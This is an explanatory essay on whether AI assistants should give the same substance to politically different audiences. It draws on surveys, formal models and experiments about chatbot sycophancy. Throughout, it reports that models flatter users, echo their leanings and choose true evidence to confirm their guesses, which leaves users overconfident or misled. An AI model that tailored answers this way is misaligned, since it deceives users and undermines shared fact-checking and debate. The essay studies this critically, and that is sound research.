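# Consistency across audiences as a condition for trusting AI on contested questions

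## What it means for an assistant to answer different people differently

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes a new answer each time it is asked a question, whereas an encyclopedia shows every reader the same page. The assistant's answer can depend on the information it has about the person asking. This is convenient for recipes or travel plans. It is more troubling for questions that divide people politically, because supporters and opponents of a policy may ask the same assistant the same question and get different accounts of the policy. Some people therefore think an assistant deserves trust on such questions only if it gives everyone the same answer in the respects that matter. Others think a good assistant should adapt, at least in part, to the person it serves.

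*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) describes how researchers at Princeton University put questions such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" through the ChatGPT accounts of Democrats and Republicans just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. If two such users, a Democrat in Ohio and a Republican in Texas, found that their answers differed, the difference could come from chance, style, relevant circumstances or a change of substance.

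### Four ways two answers can differ

A language model usually draws each piece of its text at random from a weighted list of likely continuations, so a user who asks the same question twice will get two different texts. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the position does too. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the Brookings Institution asked seven chatbots political quiz questions, repeating each question three times in fresh chat windows. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, changed its response on 42.5% of 80 questions and occasionally gave three different responses to one question. Researchers use the term "noise floor" for how much a model's answers differ when someone repeats a question under the same conditions. If the Ohio and Texas answers differ by no more than that, the users' politics may have nothing to do with the difference.

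Style covers tone, length and vocabulary. One user gets three plain paragraphs and the other gets a table full of economists' terms. If both versions contain the same facts, stated with the same confidence, the two users learn the same thing about tariffs.

Different answers can be correct for people in different circumstances. A soybean grower in Iowa who sells abroad has to worry about retaliation by other countries, while a steelworker in Ohio may gain from more expensive imports. If each asks what the tariffs mean for people in their line of work, an honest assistant has to give them different answers, and those answers would be the same if the two swapped political views. Where they live matters much less to the original question, which was about the country. It might justify a local example, but it could hardly justify a different assessment of the tariffs' effects on the country.

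The substance of an answer includes the facts it states, the confidence with which it states them, the evidence it selects, the weight it gives that evidence, and any conclusion it reaches. Suppose an assistant is asked about tariffs and tells a Democrat mainly about higher prices and a Republican mainly about customs revenue and new factories. Every sentence in both answers may be true, but the answers still differ in substance because they would give readers different pictures of the tariffs.

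### The basic terms

A *contested question* is one on which sizeable groups disagree, whether about facts, about values or about both. An *audience* is a group of users whom an assistant can tell apart, for example by their stated politics, their remembered conversations or their language. *Audience dependence* is a systematic change in the substance of an answer that results from who is asking. In symbols, if *q* is the question, *a* and *b* are two audiences and *s* is the substance of the answer, an assistant is audience-dependent on *q* when

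P(*s* | *q*, *a*) ≠ P(*s* | *q*, *b*)

with relevant circumstances held equal. The definition compares probabilities because no single pair of answers can settle the matter; a researcher needs repeated answers for each audience to separate a pattern from chance. It also holds the question fixed, which is harder than it sounds. Someone who asks "Why are the tariffs hurting families?" has asked something different from someone who asks "Are the tariffs bringing jobs back?", and the answers ought to differ somewhat for that reason alone. The wording also gives a hint of the asker's politics, however, and an assistant may respond to the hint as well as to the question.

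A *shared reference point* is a source that people who disagree can all consult, each expecting to get the same information as the others. Examples are tide tables and, in most elections, the official count.

The case for uniform answers is stronger for some contested questions than for others. "Did the tariffs raise the price of washing machines?" is a question of fact that evidence could settle. "Should a country accept higher prices for everyone to protect jobs in a few towns?" is mostly a question of value, and two people who agreed on every statistic could still answer it differently. "Have the tariffs been good for the country?" is mixed, since the answer depends both on what the tariffs did and on which effects a person cares about most. The Princeton question is also mixed, although it looks factual. Nobody can list every effect of a tariff, so any answer of readable length involves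 a judgment about which effects to mention.

### How information about the asker reaches the model

The simplest way for an assistant to learn a user's politics is for the user to state them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026), a West Virginia voter named Adam Johnson spends hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson says he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. A request can reveal just as much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a self-described liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor and asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting. Claude recommended the incumbent over a challenger from the city council. Such advice adapts to the user's goal and need not involve any change in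 the facts. But by then the conversation also contains enough for a model to guess what the user would like to hear about an issue such as tariffs.

An assistant can also use information from outside the conversation. Many assistants let users write custom instructions that accompany every new question. According to the Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory feature uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. A remark about an employer in March could affect an answer about a Senate race in October. Turning memory off does not make the user anonymous, because models can often still see the account holder's full name, approximate location and some usage data. Adapting answers to an individual through settings, memory or inference from past conversations is called *personalization*.

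The third route is the language of the question, which requires no account or stored profile. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to much the same people, but different speakers tend to use them. A question in Polish or Hindi narrows the asker's likely country, and it may also lead the model to draw on different parts of its training text.

### Why assistants tend to agree with their users

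*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, has a good deal to do with training on human approval. Having information about users does not cause it by itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. Raters are supposed to reward accuracy, but people also like agreement, and Brookings notes that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100. Under the standard formula for turning choices into scores, the agreeable answer earns a bonus equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. This small bonus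 applies in every conversation where the user's opinion shows, so training pushes the assistant toward agreement unless something else in the scoring counteracts it. The result can be an assistant that leans toward whichever opinion on tariffs the user has just expressed, rather than one with a fixed opinion.

Users sometimes notice that an assistant tailors its answers to them. Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser" in the interview with NPR. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporter that an assistant may select material that reinforces a user's leaning, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Answers can also vary by audience for reasons other than sycophancy. A memory feature built to make answers more relevant could change which evidence the assistant selects, and so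 could differences between what people have written in English and in other languages.

### How many people ask AI about politics

The Center for Information Technology Policy estimates that 8% to 40% of U.S. adults have used AI for election-related information, and attributes the upper figure to the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections.

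Wording explains much of the spread. Pew asked about current use for one set of elections. A September poll by NORC at the University of Chicago, summarized in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), counted everyone who had used *or planned to use* AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and found 21%. In March, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults why they use chatbots to learn about politics, without tying the question to an election. About 56% chose the reply "never", according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), which leaves about 44% who use chatbots for politics in some way. That is probably too high. A month earlier, Pew had found that only 49% of adults used chatbots for any purpose, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*, so Verasight's figure would mean that nine in ten chatbot users consult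 them about politics. Verasight's question assumed that people use chatbots this way, so it may have drawn in some who barely do.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots also depend on who counts as a user. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*, reports that 15% of adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year before. Another 20% did so "rarely", for a total of 35%. But in February, when Pew asked a yes-or-no question about getting news from chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that only 13% said yes. Growth cannot explain that gap, because the scale that included "rarely" had already yielded 25% in 2025. Many people who occasionally use chatbots for news evidently do not think of themselves as doing so.

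The reported rate of chatbot use for political information also varies widely depending on whether it is a share of all adults or only of chatbot users. Pew's 8% of adults is the same finding as 15% of chatbot users, a figure given in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. In a British survey reported in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,499 eligible voters right after the July 2024 general election. When respondents named their sources of political information, 9% included chatbots. When chatbot users were asked what they had used the tools for, 32% picked current affairs or political issues, which is 13% of all eligible voters.

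The low figures are the better guide to deliberate use during a campaign, but even 8% of American adults is roughly 20 million people. Exposure is much wider, since search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across these at least sometimes. Among the people who consulted chatbots about the 2026 elections, 71% did so to check the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere, according to the Fingerlakes1.com report.

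### The argument for consistency

Whether an assistant can do a referee's job if its answers shift with the asker is the point in dispute. The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. Fact-checking, education and public debate on contested questions need a shared reference point.
2. A source can be a shared reference point only if people who disagree get the same substance from it, and only if that substance is evidence about the question.
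3. People who disagree get different substance from an assistant that is audience-dependent on the question.
4. The answers of such an assistant reveal the asker more than the world, which makes them poor evidence.

An assistant whose answer to a contested question depends on who is asking cannot serve as a common source for fact-checking, education or public debate on that question.

Under this argument, consistency is necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an assistant could consistently tell everyone the same falsehood. Assistants may still vary their style and take relevant circumstances into account. The step most open to challenge is the claim that the answers reveal more about the asker than about the world. How far that is true depends on how much real products tilt their answers, because an answer that tilts slightly toward the user's party may still contain plenty of information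 about tariffs.

Three rival views reject or qualify the demand for one answer. Under *Overton pluralism*, the assistant would give every user the whole range of reasonable answers, so the response would be uniform but would not offer a single verdict. Under *steerable pluralism*, it would faithfully adopt a particular perspective, including the user's own, when someone directs it to. Under *distributional pluralism*, it would give answers in the proportions in which a target population holds them, so a view with 30% support would appear about 30% of the time.

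## Why an answer that follows the asker says little about the world

A short calculation shows how closely an assistant's answers have to follow the asker before they reveal the asker more than the world.

### The likelihood ratio

An answer is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a person multiplies the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the answer was equally likely either way, so it is not evidence and the odds stay the same.

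Suppose an impartial assistant is asked whether the tariffs raised the price of washing machines, and it answers "true" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A "true" answer is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8/0.2 = 4). A user who began with even odds should think the claim 80% likely after hearing "true".

An echoing assistant works out which way the user leans. It repeats that leaning with probability 0.6 and otherwise answers as the impartial assistant would. Suppose a user leans toward "true" but admits that the evidence so far is evenly balanced. This user will hear "true" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 if the claim is true, and with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.35, compared with 4 for the impartial assistant, so hearing "true" raises an even prior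 only to 0.575.

An answer that goes against the user's leaning is as strong as evidence as the same answer from the impartial assistant. The echoing assistant tells this user "false" only when it is answering impartially, so the ratio in favor of "false" is 0.32/0.08, which is still 4. But the user hears such an answer only 32% of the time even when the claim is false. On average, echoing removes about three quarters of the information: one answer from the impartial assistant provides 0.28 bits, and one from the echoing assistant provides 0.07.

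A user who does not know about the echoing will also be overconfident, because they will treat every answer as if its ratio were 4 and become 80% sure of something they should think 57.5% likely. An assistant may have good reason to give a knowledgeable user's opinion some weight, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes models as moving toward users' beliefs more than the evidence in those beliefs justifies.

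### What an onlooker can tell

People who see an assistant's answer in a screenshot posted to a group chat may not know what the original user believed. Suppose that half of all users lean "true" and half lean "false", that the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that users' leanings are unrelated to whether it is true. Overall, the echoing assistant says "true" to 80% of users who lean "true" and 20% of users who lean "false". If the claim is true, 62% of all users hear "true", compared with 38% if it is false. An onlooker who sees the answer "true" can therefore be 80% sure that the user leaned "true" but only 62% sure that the claim is true.

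If the echo rate were low enough, the answers would give more information about the world than about the asker. With an echo rate of *e*, the chance of hearing "true" differs by *e* between the two kinds of user, and by 0.6 × (1 − *e*) between a world where the claim is true and one where it is false. These differences are equal at *e* = 0.375, so the echo rate would have to be below that.

The crossover also depends on how accurate the assistant would be if it ignored the user. For an accuracy of *a*, it lies at (2*a* − 1)/(2*a*), which is 0.5 for an assistant that is otherwise always right and only about 0.17 for one that is right 60% of the time. So when the evidence on a question is thin, even a mild tilt toward the user is enough to make the answers reflect the asker more than the world. But the argument for consistency goes too far if it extends this claim to every audience-dependent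 assistant. At an accuracy of 0.8, an assistant that echoed its users 10% of the time would still give answers that mostly reflect the world.

Suppose two neighbors with opposite leanings each consult the echoing assistant to settle an argument about the claim. Whether or not the claim is true, there is a 63% chance that both will hear their own side. In that case, a ratio of 1.35 in favor of the claim cancels a ratio of 1.35 against it, so the two answers together provide no evidence either way. If both neighbors hear "true", the combined ratio is 1.35 × 4 = 5.4, which is stronger evidence than a single impartial answer.

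### When the evidence is chosen to fit the user's guess

Most assistants give examples, studies and arguments along with a verdict, and an agreeable assistant can pick these to suit the user. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this would affect a perfectly rational user who did not suspect it.

Their user is considering several hypotheses and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h*). The user picks one of them, *h\**, with a chance equal to its probability, and mentions it to the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and return some fact *d* generated by the real world, and over many rounds the user would settle on the hypothesis that best matches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead returns a fact of the kind one would expect to see if *h\** were correct. Over all the guesses the user might make,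 the chance of receiving a particular fact is

p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h\**) p(*h\**)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is exactly the chance the user gave to that fact before asking. Bayes' rule has the same quantity in its denominator, so it cancels when one averages the user's new belief over all the facts the chatbot might return:

E[p(*h* | *d*)] = Σ p(*d*) × p(*d* | *h*) p(*h*) / p(*d*) = p(*h*) × Σ p(*d* | *h*) = p(*h*)

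On average, the asker's belief does not change. More conversation does not help, because the calculation does not depend on the true state of the world.

An individual user who keeps mentioning the same hypothesis keeps receiving facts that fit it, and becomes steadily more confident in it. If everyone in a town gives even odds to two explanations for a factory closure and discusses the matter with this chatbot, nearly all of them eventually become certain, half of one explanation and half of the other, while the town's average opinion stays at fifty-fifty. The average stays the same because users mention each explanation in proportion to the probability they give it. It would be worse if people always mentioned their favorite explanation, because they would on average become more confident in it.

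To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers had to be even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule.

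The chatbot behaved differently for each of the five groups. For one group, it used a prepared list of random even numbers and ignored the participant's guess. For another, it looked for sequences that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had said "increases by two". For a third, it looked for sequences that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. For a fourth, it was instructed to praise the participant's thinking. The last group had GPT-5.1 with no instructions beyond running the game.

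Of the participants who received random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. The rates were 14.1% for sequences that broke the guess, 11.8% for the chatbot that gave praise, and 8.4% for sequences that fitted the guess. Confidence rose by about 5 points with the default chatbot and 10 points with the confirming one, and fell by 57 points among people who saw random sequences. Most of them also failed to find the rule, but their confidence ratings suggest they knew they had failed. Theirs was also the only group in which the chatbot chose evidence independently of what the participant believed.

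The large gap between random sequences and the default chatbot came from an exploratory comparison, although it is far too large to be due to chance. In one of the planned comparisons, sequences that broke the guess led to more discoveries than sequences that fitted it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of the random group and 2% of the confirming group leaving without giving a final confidence rating. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better alone.

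The game also suits the theory unusually well because "even numbers going up by two" is a special case of the true rule, so no sequence that fits the guess can show that it is too narrow. Someone with a mistaken view of tariffs is more likely to come across contrary evidence by accident. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether the effect is weaker in politics, because people's opinions are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offense on political topics.

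### Misled by true facts

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that stopping assistants from stating falsehoods is only a partial remedy (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*).

The simulated user starts with even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round, the user voices an opinion chosen at random according to their current belief. The chatbot then privately looks at two items of news, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and otherwise points away from it, and reports on one. With probability π, it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion the user just voiced. Otherwise, it reports one of the two items at random. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of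 eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

When the chatbot could invent news, users almost never became certain of something false at π = 0, but they did in half of all conversations at π = 1, where they became certain of whichever opinion they had voiced first. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer people at every level of π above zero, so invention alone did not explain the result. Restricting the chatbot to true news made false certainty less common, but its rate still rose with π, and the increase was statistically significant even at π = 0.1.

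In the model, even true news can mislead. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user has just expressed doubts. An impartial chatbot would report something alarming 40% of the time. A chatbot that always looks for something alarming will find it unless both items are reassuring, so it reports alarming news 64% of the time. The user treats every alarming item as evidence with a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 against vaccines. The correct ratio is only 0.84/0.64, about 1.3, because this chatbot would probably have found something alarming anyway. The correct ratio for a reassuring item is 2.25 in favor of vaccines, since the chatbot reports one only when it finds nothing alarming, but the user counts it as 1.5. So the user overrates evidence that supports their doubts, underrates evidence against them, and hears too much of the supporting kind.

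*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) illustrates the same pattern with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user suggests fasting is well supported, and the assistant replies that studies have found clear benefits for weight and metabolism. The other suggests it is a fad, and the assistant replies that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both replies may be accurate, because fasting could well help people lose weight and still be no better than other diets.

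The model is harsher than real life because its simulated user has no other source of information. A person who also reads a newspaper gets some evidence that does not depend on their own opinions. The simulation also runs for a hundred rounds on one subject, far more than most people will spend asking about a ballot measure. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests to put the sycophancy of real chatbots, π, at roughly 50% to 70%. But Batista and Griffiths report that in the same tests, which used medical and mathematical questions, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The choice between these figures matters because they fall on opposite sides of the 0.375 crossover.

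### "You only believe that because …"

Philosophers argued about a version of this problem before chatbots existed. People often try to discredit a belief by pointing to its cause, as in "you only think that because you're a liberal." White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins by separating the causes of a belief from the grounds for it. Someone might believe that a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory is both a cause of the belief and a reason to think it true. Being a liberal may cause someone to hold a belief about tariffs without being a reason to think that belief true.

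In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence on a person's belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later realized that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which depend on facts. Harvard students mostly rejected it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he seemed to believe in the distinction because of which university he had chosen.

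Users of an assistant whose answers depend on the audience are in a similar position. A Democrat who learned about the tariffs from one might have come away with the opposite belief if they had been a Republican, even though party membership has no bearing on the price of washing machines. The simplest principle, that people should give up any belief that an irrelevant fact about them would have reversed, is too strong. Upbringing shapes nearly everything people think about politics and religion, so the principle would leave them with almost no opinions. The standard replies to the worry about such beliefs are that it is mistaken or that it is really about something else.

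One reply, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that what matters is whether a person has good reasons for a belief, and that someone who does can feel fortunate to have had an upbringing that led to it. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients and find it convincing. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants, perhaps including you, received subliminal cues that made them read the data that way. It would be absurd to answer that pet therapy works and you believe it does, so you must have been in the lucky half. A belief under suspicion cannot be evidence of its own reliability. A user who learns that an assistant echoes people's opinions is in much the same situation, and cannot defend the assistant by saying that its answer was right.

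According to permissivism, the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. If so, you haven't necessarily made a mistake just because you could easily have held a different opinion. Vavova partly accepts this, but notes that an irrelevant influence may still have led you to violate your own standards, for instance through wishful thinking. Permissivism is most plausible for questions of value, such as whether protecting jobs in a few towns justifies higher prices for everyone. It is a much weaker defense of an assistant that gives Democrats and Republicans different accounts of what washing machines cost.

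White argues that such cases are troubling only because they involve disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that equally capable philosophers at Harvard thought otherwise. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, nobody would be left to disagree, but people would still have reason to distrust their beliefs. The echoing assistant provides an example that supports her reply. If all its users leaned "true", they might disagree very little, but a "true" answer would still have a ratio of only 1.35.

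The remaining worry is that requiring people to prove their beliefs free of irrelevant influences before relying on them would lead to scepticism, since any proof would depend on further beliefs. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. The mere possibility of error is not such a reason. In her example, a friend who remarks that you might be a brain in a vat gives you no reason to revise your beliefs, but a friend who confesses to having tossed a coin to decide whether to turn you into one does, because the confession makes error probable.

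Under this requirement, measurements showing that an assistant tailors its answers are a reason to distrust it, but the mere thought that it might is not. Vavova says that no general rule can fix how far a person should revise their confidence, but someone who knows the echo rate can use the likelihood ratio to work it out. In the washing machine example, confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.575. Many real users will have only a vague suspicion. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses such "gray cases", in which learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify a change of mind, and argues that it can still give a person reason to look further. A user could open the studies that the assistant cited or search for ones it left out. Cohen could at least review the arguments about analytic statements, but a user who took a one-word verdict on trust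 has no arguments or studies to review.

### Can users correct for it?

Someone who knows their bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can still work out their weight. By the same reasoning, a user who knows how an assistant tailors its answers could correct for the tailoring and lose no information.

Users can sometimes undo this kind of tailoring. Suppose an assistant always shifts its estimate of the price increase one percentage point toward the user's own guess. A user who knows this can recover the original estimate by shifting the figure back. The tailoring in Cheng and Reshidi's model is also reversible. A company sets a fixed rule for turning the AI model's assessment into the figure that users see, and a higher assessment always produces a higher figure. Anyone who knew the rule, and knew which AI model they were dealing with, could work backward to the assessment.

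The echoing assistant, by contrast, replaces its impartial answer with the user's opinion. A user who knows the echo rate will correctly stop at 0.575 confidence, but cannot find out what the impartial answer would have been.

Users can sometimes correct almost fully for selective reporting. If a user in Chandra and colleagues' model knew for certain that the chatbot always reported the most welcome true item, they could apply the correct ratios of 1.3 and 2.25. They would then learn slightly more from each report than from an impartial chatbot's, because they could infer both pieces of news from an unwelcome item. This is the strongest form of the objection, but it requires the user to know exactly how sycophantic the chatbot is.

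Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π from its behavior. False certainty became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could invent news, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial chatbot for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and then declined, since a very sycophantic chatbot is easy to detect. When the chatbot could report only true news, the rate kept rising with π, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invention. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

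These failures are necessarily rare for a user who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot works, including how likely each level of sycophancy is. Averaged over those levels, the user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. Protection from error is a modest benefit, though. When π was high and the chatbot could invent news, informed users generally concluded that it was unreliable and stayed near even odds, so they avoided deception but learned very little about vaccines.

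The best evidence on whether real people correct for sycophancy favors the objection. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision they then had either no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet chatting with it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without any chat. It also improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect on the gap, 82%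 expected it to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and allow for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.29 standard deviations and less frequent users by only 0.07, which fits that explanation but does not prove it. The ordinary chatbot's limited slant also helps explain the convergence, since 38% of the considerations it raised went against the participant's leaning. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and chatting with it left the gap about where it would have been without a chat. People used to ordinary flattery apparently did not adjust fully for the stronger kind.

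These figures can be roughly compared with the washing machine example, where the chance of hearing "true" differed between the two kinds of user by exactly the echo rate. By that measure, the ordinary chatbot's slant is about 0.29, below the crossover of 0.375, and the sycophantic one's is 0.59, above it. The match is weak evidence, because an argument differs from a verdict and the crossover assumes an accuracy of 0.8. Still, it suggests that a moderately slanted assistant can leave its users better informed, and that the benefit disappears as the slant grows.

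Even when users know that a company tailors its AI's answers, the company may still have a reason to do it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, users know the company's reporting rule but not whether the AI is as reliable in their field as the company advertises, and the company wants it to look reliable. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, because bold answers make the AI look well informed. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does better by moving some answers toward what users already believe, where fewer people will check. The model includes no direct reward for agreement, so the sycophancy comes entirely from users' tendency to check surprising answers more often.

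Correction is hardest for people who did not ask the question. An onlooker who knows which way the user leaned can give a "true" answer its proper ratio, which is 1.35 if the user leaned "true" and 4 if the user leaned "false." An onlooker who does not know has to use the ratio for the average case, about 1.6. Even the user may lack the necessary information, because an assistant with memory can respond to an opinion that the user mentioned months ago and has since forgotten.

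## Why fact-checking, teaching and public debate need a common source

Someone who alone consults an assistant that echoes its users' views risks being wrong or overconfident. People who have to settle something together face further problems, some of which would arise even if everything the assistant told each of them were true.

### How each use fails

Users of the social network X ask its assistant, Grok, thousands of times a day whether something is true, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. One asked whether heating and cooling companies really mark up refrigerant by 1,000% to 2,000%, which they do. Another asked whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030, which they weren't. When people ask during an argument, the response helps only if the other side would have received the same answer.

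Suppose the two neighbors who disagree about washing machine prices each consult an assistant separately. The impartial assistant, which is right 80% of the time, gives them the same verdict in 68% of cases, and 94% of those shared verdicts are correct. The echoing assistant gives them the same verdict in only 35% of cases. It usually agrees with whichever neighbor is asking, so both return to the argument with new support from the same source. If they read a single answer from the impartial assistant together, they would always get the same verdict, though it would be wrong one time in five.

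In teaching, different answers interfere with assessment. A White House order on AI, quoted in The Argument, predicts that the technology will play "a critical role in how Americans of all ages learn new skills". Suppose an examiner expects pupils to know five effects of tariffs: higher prices, customs revenue, protected jobs, retaliation against exporters, and more expensive parts for manufacturers. One pupil's assistant covers prices, retaliation and parts, while another's covers prices, revenue and jobs. Both pupils learn everything they read and score three out of five, but they have only one effect in common. The teacher cannot tell from the identical marks that the pupils need different lessons. If the assistants had also reached different conclusions, one pupil would lose marks for repeating what they had learned.

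When an AI assistant gives people different facts, they can mistake a factual disagreement for a difference in values. Suppose two citizens would each pay up to $100 a year to protect factory jobs, and an assistant tells one that the tariffs cost a typical household $50 and tells the other that they cost $500. The first votes for the tariffs and concludes that the second doesn't care about workers, while the second votes against them and concludes that the first doesn't care about poor families. Comparing figures would clear this up, but neither has much reason to suggest it because, unlike readers of rival newspapers, they believe they have consulted the same source.

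### Speaking to two audiences at once

Economists have studied whether a speaker is more honest in front of a mixed audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes a speaker who knows which of two possible states of the world is true and addresses two audiences who don't. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk" because the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Each audience chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state, but the speaker may want an audience to choose the wrong one.

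Suppose a senator has seen an unpublished study of whether the tariffs raised washing machine prices. Democrats want to hear that they did, and Republicans want to hear that they did not. The senator values approval, so an audience believing what it wants to hear is worth 2 points more to the senator than its believing the opposite. The senator also cares a little about the truth, so a true belief is worth 1 point more than a false one. The table shows the senator's gain when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

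| What the study found | Democrats believe it | Republicans believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rose | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Prices did not rise | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In a private meeting with Democrats, the senator would say that prices rose, whatever the study had found, because admitting that they did not would lose the senator a point. Democrats who understand this should ignore the claim. Republicans should also ignore what the senator tells them privately, because the senator would tell them that prices did not rise, whatever the study had found. In front of both groups, telling the truth gains the senator 2 points whether or not prices rose, so a public statement is credible even though neither private one is. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*.

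In their notation, the speaker gains *v*₁ from telling one audience the truth in state 1 and *v*₂ in state 2; the gains with the other audience are *w*₁ and *w*₂. Honesty is credible to the first audience in private if neither *v* is negative, and to the second if neither *w* is. It is credible in public if *v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

Given the senator's motives, he or she stays honest in public as long as the smaller group makes up at least a quarter of the audience. Below that, the senator does better by telling the majority what it wants to hear. If the senator cared only about approval, the gains and losses would cancel only when the two groups were exactly equal in size, and the senator would then be indifferent between honesty and flattery. A mixed audience can therefore keep a speaker honest only if the speaker already has some motive for honesty, even a weak one.

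Adding a second audience can also do harm. Suppose the senator addresses both undecided voters, who have no preference between the two answers, and committed Republicans, who now value a welcome belief 3 points more than an unwelcome one.

| What the study found | Undecided voters believe it | Republicans believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rose | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Prices did not rise | +1 | +4 | +5 |

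The senator would tell undecided voters the truth in private, but in public would deny a price rise even if there had been one, so those voters would learn nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion* and give the example of reference letters, which may be less honest if the subject will read them. In their model, subversion cannot be mutual. If the speaker would be honest with each audience alone, no entry in either column is negative, so no total can be negative.

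*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended the analysis from two states to a continuous scale, such as the size of a price increase. Speaking publicly commits the speaker "not to tell each receiver a different lie". When the speaker cares equally about two audiences, a public statement is as informative as one made to a single listener whose bias is the average of theirs. If the biases are equal and opposite, the speaker can reveal the exact figure, however large the biases are.

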